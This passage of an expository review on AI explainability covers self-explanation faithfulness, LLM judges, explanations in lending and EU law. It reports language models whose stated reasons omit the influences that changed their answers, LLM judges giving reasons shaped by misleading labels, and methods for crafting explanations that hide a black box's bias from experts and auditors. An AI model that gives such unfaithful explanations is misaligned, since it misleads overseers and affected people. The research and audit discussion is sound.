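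Evidence of transfer from one kind of insertion to the other is even weaker. In Cheah and colleagues' table of results, the Llama model trained on random words and tested on opinions had a correlation of only 0.057, little better than the 0.038 it had before training. They highlight a correlation of 0.178 for this model as a sign that it had partly learned a general rule connecting influence with disclosure, but the table lists that figure for the model trained on opinions and tested on random words.

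They also point out a flaw in the reward. Before training began, the experimenters labelled which insertions were influential, but training can change the model's decisions. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from decisions shifting to match the old labels. The explanations also became shorter, particularly when the model mentioned no influence, so readers may get less context along with fewer false disclosures.

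Karvonen and colleagues report a similar gap in work by Hase and Potts (2026), whose method gained 35 percentage points on planted hints but only 2 on general benchmark questions. Karvonen and colleagues themselves used CHIVE's experiments to train a model to predict whether a proposed edit to one of its conversations would have changed its behaviour. The skill carried over to conversations from a different source and to planted hints, which had not appeared in the training. But an observer who already has an edit in mind can test it directly. Training gave weaker and mixed results on the harder task of volunteering a cause that nobody has asked about.

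### Judging explanations by what people can do with them

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose paying more attention to actionability, or how well an explanation helps people make better-informed decisions and act on them. Even a perfectly faithful explanation can be too technical for the person who needs it. They suggest that a language model could translate technical attribution scores into plain language, set out arguments for a human decision-maker, or contribute a range of viewpoints to a group's deliberation.

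They present actionability as an addition to faithfulness, not a replacement for it, and state that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. This seems to conflict with their description of self-explanations as questionably faithful and potentially highly actionable. The two claims are compatible if the explanation serves as an argument about the case and not as a report on the model. In their medical example, a model lists the evidence for and against several diagnoses, and the doctor decides. The doctor can check each item against the patient's file, so it doesn't matter how the model came up with the list.

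For a refused loan applicant, by contrast, an explanation's usefulness depends on its faithfulness, because the applicant needs to know what led the model to refuse. If the explanation cites income but the real cause was a postcode, the applicant may spend a year earning more and be refused again.

Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest measuring actionability with experiments that compare people's accuracy, confidence and speed with and without explanations. These experiments would be worth running, because the paper only proposes them. They would also need to include cases where the model is wrong, since research the paper cites found that people were often persuaded by a model's explanation even though its answer was incorrect. If the model is usually right, average results could improve even if explanations mislead people when it is wrong.

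### When a model explains a verdict on someone else's work

Companies and researchers increasingly use language models to judge other systems' output, and several studies of faithfulness rely on them to read explanations. Irrelevant information can sway a model's judgment, and the model can then give reasons that sound as if they were based on the work itself. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested this mainly with pairs of summaries that had the same content in different words. They labelled one summary as written by a language model and the other as written by a traditional program. The same language model had written both, so the labels gave no reason to prefer either one.

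In one experiment, five open-weight models chose a summary, were told that the labels had been swapped, and chose again. They reversed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time. Some of these reversals may have been a reaction to being corrected, because the wrong labels alone had barely moved verdicts towards the summary the labels favoured.

Misleading labels could change a model's explanation without changing its verdict. About 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations used language that matched the label, even though its verdict was the same as without labels. The share was 25% to 35% for Llama 3.1 8B and 10% or less for the other three models. Tapwal and colleagues also report that the explanations drifted by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible). By their formula, the two explanations would be close to opposites in meaning, which is hard to believe of two comments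 on the same summaries, so the share of matching language is more credible evidence.

Their remedy has the judge first write notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, supporting each note with quotations. The judge then scores the summaries from those notes alone, and only afterwards gives a verdict. This cut reversals to between 5% and 22%. It also made the judges much more likely to declare a tie, which was the sensible verdict on summaries with the same content. Asking for reasoning on the same four criteria without recording the evidence first left reversals at 76% to 82%. When the experimenters padded one summary with redundant text, those instructions made the judges more susceptible to the padding than a plain request for a verdict did.

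The experiments covered only summaries and models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals. Fixing the evidence first is still useful in practice because a person can check the quotations against the document. However, the judge may still have had a preference when it chose what to quote.

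## What explanations can do for auditors, courts and affected people

Bordt and colleagues distinguish between cooperative and adversarial settings. In a cooperative setting, everyone involved wants the system to work well. A developer who wants to know why her model mistook a husky for a wolf, for example, has no reason to mislead herself. Scientific research is also cooperative, and so, to a degree, is medical diagnosis, since a company that builds software for spotting skin cancer will work closely with the doctors who use it. In an adversarial setting, such as a loan application or a bail hearing, the organisation that owns the model usually supplies the explanation too, and it benefits from one that nobody can contest. When a bank explains why it refused a loan, for example, the applicant may use whatever it discloses to challenge the decision.

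The setting affects how much the weaknesses of post-hoc methods matter. A developer who finds 100 counterfactuals for one case can learn from several of them, while the applicant receives only the one the bank selected. If LIME and SHAP disagree, the developer can investigate, but the applicant never sees the second explanation.

Explanations have limits even when the parties share interests. Bordt and colleagues imagine a diagnostic model that receives a patient's age and blood pressure but not whether the patient smokes. Even if smoking caused the disease, the explanation may point to age, because it can only include what the model receives. It may describe the model accurately and still mislead a doctor who takes it as an explanation of the disease. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish why a system denied someone credit from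 why that person is not creditworthy. They add that even data scientists with experience in causal inference have trouble keeping the two questions apart.

Many real settings are partly cooperative and partly adversarial. A hospital's software supplier wants doctors to keep using its product, but the doctors need to know when to overrule it, and an explanation that encourages them to keep using it can make that harder to judge. Asking who would gain from a misleading explanation is therefore more useful than classifying whole industries as cooperative or adversarial.

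### The case for ignoring the explanation

Suppose the refused applicant takes the bank's letter to an examiner, who could be a regulator or an expert working for a court. The letter states that £10,000 more income would have secured the loan. The bank's model also takes points off for certain postcodes, which the letter leaves out. Bordt and colleagues' argument then runs as follows:

1. To find out whether the letter describes the model at all, the examiner has to enter the applicant's details with an income of £40,000 and look at the result. She needs to be able to query the model.
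2. Anyone who can do that can also change the postcode, or run a set of test cases of her own choosing and compare the approval rates of different groups.
3. These tests answer her questions directly. The bank's explanation adds nothing to them, and the bank had every reason to keep discrimination out of it.
4. If she can't query the model, she can't check the letter and has to trust the bank.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations of single decisions are either trivial or harmful in adversarial settings. More access doesn't change their view. An examiner with a bank's source code and training data could confirm that the bank ran a standard explanation method with sensible settings, which would rule out some kinds of manipulation. But several methods and settings are sensible, so she would have no correct explanation to compare with the bank's. She also couldn't easily object to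 the bank's choice of model if it predicts well. They would still advise her to run her own tests.

The argument is strongest against using a provider's explanation to detect discrimination. But it depends on the second step, and Bordt and colleagues leave open how much an examiner can learn from queries alone. Direct tests also require some trust that the examiner is testing the model that made the decisions, because a company can answer her with a compliant model while using another one for the public.

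### Finding the right test

An examiner who can test anything still has to decide what to test. The German Credit data have 20 features, so there are 20 single features and 190 pairs to test. Using the earlier figure of 7,400 runs to detect a modest effect, testing the single features would take 148,000 runs and testing the pairs about 1.4 million. That is manageable for a small credit model, but not for a slow one or one whose owner limits queries. An explanation that points to the postcode could save most of that work.

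Bordt and colleagues can accept much of this. They acknowledge that an examiner's tests may resemble some explanation methods, and insist only that she design and run them herself. They object mainly to letting the bank choose the tests. An examiner may reasonably look for leads by running SHAP on the bank's model with a baseline she has picked.

An auditor should give an explanation more weight when it counts against the company that produced it. A bank has no motive to make itself look guilty, so a large score for ethnicity in its own explanation is a good reason to investigate, though the score may be wrong about the direction or size of the effect. A score of zero is much weaker evidence, and doesn't justify closing an investigation when the company has a motive to hide bias, because the company can conceal bias from LIME and SHAP or choose a baseline that removes it.

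### What an applicant can do without access

The applicant cannot query the model but can still spot some errors in the explanation. If the letter gives their income as £20,000 and they earn £30,000, a payslip is enough to contest the decision. An explanation can also contradict the outcome it is supposed to explain, as happened in an Austrian case that reached the EU's highest court.

An explanation also puts the bank on record. If its letter states that an income of £40,000 would have been enough, a refused applicant with that income and otherwise identical details could expose the error, as could an expert who later gets access to the model. Bordt and colleagues' own account of trust supports this reply. They argue that a provider has an incentive to explain correctly only if someone can test its explanations and it has to keep dealing with the people who receive them. A regulator could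 create both conditions by making banks keep their explanations and checking a random sample. If it checked one in 100, and a bank issued 500 false explanations a year, the chance that all of them would escape is

$$0.99^{500}\approx 0.007$$

or less than 1%. The sum assumes that each check would expose a false explanation. It offers no protection against a true explanation chosen for what it leaves out, which is the problem that most concerns Bordt and colleagues.

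Applicants can also pool their letters, which Bordt and colleagues treat as a limited form of querying. But accepted applicants seldom complain. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the bank refuses 400 of the men and 600 of the women. Women then make up 60% of those refused. They would also make up 60% if 1,500 women and 1,000 men had applied and the bank had refused both at the same rate. Applicants can't tell these two situations apart from pooled complaints without information about the people the bank accepted.

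### How practitioners use explanations

In a survey published at ICML in 2026, Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners how they choose and check explanation methods. Feature attribution was the most common type, used by 24 people (70.6%), who between them named 16 techniques. When asked why they had picked a method, 18 cited ease of implementation or good documentation, 16 cited popularity, and only 10 cited rigorous research behind it.

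Their checks were often weak. Fifteen people compared the explanations with expert knowledge, which mostly tests plausibility, because an expert may approve of reasons the model never used. Twelve used quantitative measures and four ran user studies. Eight (23.5%) had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. Fifteen (44.1%) said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and the same number had trouble explaining the results to end users.

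Even so, 26 of the 34 (76.5%) found the methods at least moderately helpful, including 15 who found them significantly helpful. At least seven people must have found explanations helpful without knowing how to tell a good one from a bad one. They may have been right. A developer loses only an afternoon by following up a misleading score and may find a bug by following up a good one, and testing the repaired model will show whether the score was useful. But people can also feel that they understand a model when they don't. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite earlier research in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations that they had misunderstood and misused. They also warn that people who liked explanations may have been more willing to answer the survey.

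Only three of the 34 in the survey had used explanations to comply with regulations. The survey is therefore reasonable evidence that people find explanations useful in cooperative work, where they can go back to the model and try things, but it contains almost no evidence about refused applicants or the officials who act for them.

Research papers could in principle fill that gap, but few measure what explanations do for people. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers on explanation from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 77% proposed a new method and 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness, but only 11% included a user study. These percentages are approximate, since the researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88%. The count also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies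 are more common.

### Whether explanations improve people's decisions

*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) provides the clearest evidence that a misleading explanation can win undeserved trust. Lakkaraju and Bastani developed a theory of how an explanation can agree closely with a black box without reflecting its biases, and a way to generate such explanations. When they showed these explanations to experts in the field where the black box would be used, the experts were led to trust a problematic model. Their expertise evidently did not protect them, which makes sense because an expert can judge whether the stated reasons are good but not whether the model used them.

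The experiment with wolves and huskies had the opposite result. The students trusted the classifier less after LIME's explanations revealed its flaw. Together, the studies suggest that people respond to what an explanation contains, so an accurate one can help them, but they can't tell from the explanation alone whether it is accurate. Neither study shows how often misleading explanations occur when nobody intends to produce them.

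Martens and colleagues link the problem to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. In the 2025 preprint of the same paper, they describe a doctor who follows a flawed treatment recommendation because the explanation doesn't conflict with what the doctor already believes. The explanation makes the doctor feel they understand the model, so they are less likely to reexamine the recommendation.

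A study that measured only the doctor's average accuracy could miss this harm. Imagine a model that chooses between two diagnoses and is right in 80 of 100 cases. Without explanations, the doctor accepts 64 of the 80 correct answers and overrules 10 of the 20 wrong ones:

$$64+10=74\text{ correct decisions}$$

With persuasive explanations, the doctor accepts 76 of the correct answers but overrules only 3 of the wrong ones:

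$$76+3=79\text{ correct decisions}$$

Accuracy has risen by five points, which a hospital might welcome, but the doctor now catches only 3 of the model's errors instead of 10. The doctor and the model together do slightly worse than the model would alone. If the hospital employs the doctor to check the model, the explanations have weakened that check. A study of oversight should therefore report separately how often people accept correct answers and how often they catch wrong ones.

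### What EU law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions made without human involvement that have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 permits them only when they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Scholars argued for years over whether that amounted to a right to an explanation. In 2022 Bordt and colleagues found no such general right in the GDPR and expected that the courts would have to settle what the law required.

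In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her not creditworthy. When she asked how it had reached her score, the agency said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. CK could see that something was wrong without querying the model, because the information the agency gave her, including the score itself, showed very good credit standing. The Vienna court handling her case saw clear signs that this information was false.

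The Court of Justice held that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. The explanation must cover the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, and its main purpose is to let them contest the decision. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A short statement of the criteria, or a counterfactual, might therefore be enough.

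The Vienna court also asked how anyone could check such an explanation. Its expert recommended giving CK the data that the agency had used, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that she could verify all this, he also recommended a list of scores that the same rule had produced over the six months before and after hers. These are in effect the pooled records that applicants can't collect for themselves, but they contain other people's data and perhaps trade secrets. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's briefing on the judgment, *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025), a company that claims a trade secret must disclose it to the competent court or supervisory authority. That body then weighs the competing rights, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information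 on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). CK may never see the formula, but the court or authority can compare it with the explanation she received.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems that it classifies as high-risk, a group that includes the scoring of individuals for credit. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of them:

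| Provision | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, on request | Already applies |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Limits on fully automated decisions, with a right to contest many of them | Already applies |
| AI Act, Article 13 | High-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems covered by EU product-safety law |
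| AI Act, Article 14 | Human oversight of high-risk systems | The same dates |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the decision's main elements | 2 August 2026, but see below |

Articles 13 and 14 mainly help the bank's own staff. Bordt and colleagues, who studied the draft Act, read Article 13 as requiring transparency about how a system works, but not necessarily an explanation in the computer scientist's sense. Article 86 is meant for the refused applicant and covers most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists. According to Agent Liability EU's compliance guide, *EU AI Act Article 86*, the duty to explain falls on the organisation that uses the system, not on the developer, and applies even if a human took the final decision. A bank that has an employee approve each refusal may avoid Article 22 of the GDPR, but it would not avoid Article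 86.

It is doubtful that anyone can rely on Article 86 yet. The Omnibus did not amend it, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, a law firm's guide, confirms that the Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk start to apply only in December 2027. The Omnibus also exempts organisations from the Act's rules for high-risk systems already in use before the new dates, unless the design of those systems changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Together, these provisions seem to leave a person refused by a private bank in October 2026 with a right under Article 86 that covers hardly any systems, so the law that can help them now is the GDPR.

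None of these provisions names faithfulness as a standard or sets a test for it. The Court of Justice of the European Union comes closest with the words "actually applied". Martens and colleagues give the example of an unfaithful explanation that cites stable employment when the model never used it. That explanation should fail because it doesn't describe the procedure actually applied. The judges also interpreted Article 15 as covering all relevant information about the procedure, so an applicant could argue that a bank can't mention their income but omit a deduction for their postcode. But an explanation also has to be concise, and a bank will argue that whatever it omitted was not relevant. European law therefore appears to forbid false explanations of fully automated decisions, but it is much less clear how it treats true explanations that omit something important.

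Even a complete and faithful explanation may not satisfy the law. Bordt and colleagues report broad agreement that the GDPR requires decision-makers to justify automated decisions. If a bank truthfully tells an applicant that its model took points off for their postcode, the applicant knows why they were refused, but the bank still has to show that the deduction is acceptable.

### Readable models, outcome tests and inspection

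There are other ways to hold a decision-maker to account, and they differ mainly in what the examiner has to be able to see:

| Approach | Access needed | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's explanation | None | What the provider is willing to state on record |
| Readable model | The rule itself | Exactly how the model treats every case |
| Outcome statistics | Decisions on real people, with their group membership | Whether groups fare differently |
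| Paired queries | Permission to submit invented cases | Whether changing one fact changes the decision |
| Inspection | Code, training data and the model's internals | How the company built the model and which inputs it can use |

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who co-wrote *Position*, has argued since 2019 that high-stakes decisions should be made with readable models rather than with black boxes and explanations of them. Her argument is clearest for a substitute model. If the substitute agrees with the black box in every case, the bank could use it and discard the black box. If it disagrees in some cases, its account of those cases is wrong, and the people concerned have received a false explanation. The argument applies less directly to a counterfactual, which can be exactly true of one decision without reproducing the whole model. Counterfactuals have a different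 weakness, because a bank can choose among many true ones.

Readable models lost little accuracy in Bordt and colleagues' experiments. On the diabetes records, the linear regression was only three percentage points less accurate than the random forest, and on the breast cancer data both kinds of model had similarly low errors. The usual objection to readable models is that they predict less well. Martens and colleagues attribute the success of current models to methods too complex for people to read, and Bordt and colleagues accept that insisting on readable models might impede innovation. Three more mistakes per 100 patients could matter a good deal in medicine, but in lending a regulator might accept a similar loss of accuracy in exchange for a rule that every applicant can check. The experiments cover two small problems with a few well-defined features, and the results can't be extended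 to images or language. But many contested decisions, including credit, rest on tables of that kind, so a company that wants to use a black box there should have to show how much accuracy it gains.

People can dispute a rule they can read, but reading it doesn't settle the dispute. Anyone can see that a rule deducts points for living in a district, but they need data about the residents to discover that the deduction falls mostly on one ethnic group. Companies may also resist publishing their rules. Even a single counterfactual can reveal a bank's income threshold, as Martens and colleagues note, and a readable model would reveal all of its rules. Bordt and colleagues knew of no research on how well readable models work when their owners have something to hide.

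An examiner can compute outcome statistics without access to the model by comparing men's and women's approval rates in the bank's record of decisions. With 100 men and 100 women and approval rates around one half, chance alone typically shifts the difference by about seven percentage points, so a gap of 20 points stands out clearly. The examiner would need 16 times as many people for a gap of five points to stand out as clearly. She would then have to find out whether the groups differed in income or debt, because unequal rates don't by themselves show that the bank treats similar people differently.

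She also has to know who belongs to which group, and privacy law makes that data hard to collect. The European Union eased this problem in the Omnibus by letting more organisations process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Previously, only developers of high-risk systems could do this. Now organisations that use those systems can too, as can developers and users of other AI systems.

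Statistics on outcomes can miss unequal treatment that cancels out. Popoola and Sheppard warn that a model can meet every standard criterion of fair outcomes and still reason differently about different groups. In their example, two applicants who are identical except for their group both get a loan, but the model penalises one of them more heavily for debt. Suppose a bank requires 68 points and uses these rules, with amounts in thousands of pounds:

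$$\text{Group A: } 2\times\text{income}-\text{debt}\qquad\text{Group B: } 2\times\text{income}-2\times\text{debt}+8$$

People in Group B do better than their counterparts in Group A if they owe less than £8,000 and worse if they owe more, so the two groups' approval rates could be equal. But an applicant who earns £40,000 and owes £12,000 gets 68 points in Group A and 64 in Group B. An examiner who submitted the same application twice, changing only the group, would find the difference at once. Popoola and Sheppard's warning is a good reason to check more than approval rates, but it doesn't show that direct testing fails. Paired queries like this can detect any difference in reasoning that changes a decision, provided the examiner tries the right cases.

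Inspecting a model can answer questions that querying it can't. If two features match for every real applicant, an examiner has to inspect the model to find out which one it uses, or else rely on its answers about made-up applicants. European authorities have some inspection powers. Under the GDPR, data protection authorities can demand all the information they need for their work. Under the AI Act as amended, bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation through market surveillance authorities. Documentation provides less than access to a running model would, and regulators also need staff who can understand what they receive.

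For language models the choice is narrower, because nobody knows how to build a readable one. Methods for inspecting their internals are still being researched. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite studies in which sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking a network's internal state into parts that people can label, did worse than simpler methods at steering a model's behaviour. The model's own written reasoning isn't a reliable substitute because, as the hint tests showed, it can leave out an influence that changed the answer. Paired queries work for language models as well as for other models. An examiner can submit the same loan application many times with each of two postcodes and compare the number of refusals, whatever reasons the model gives.
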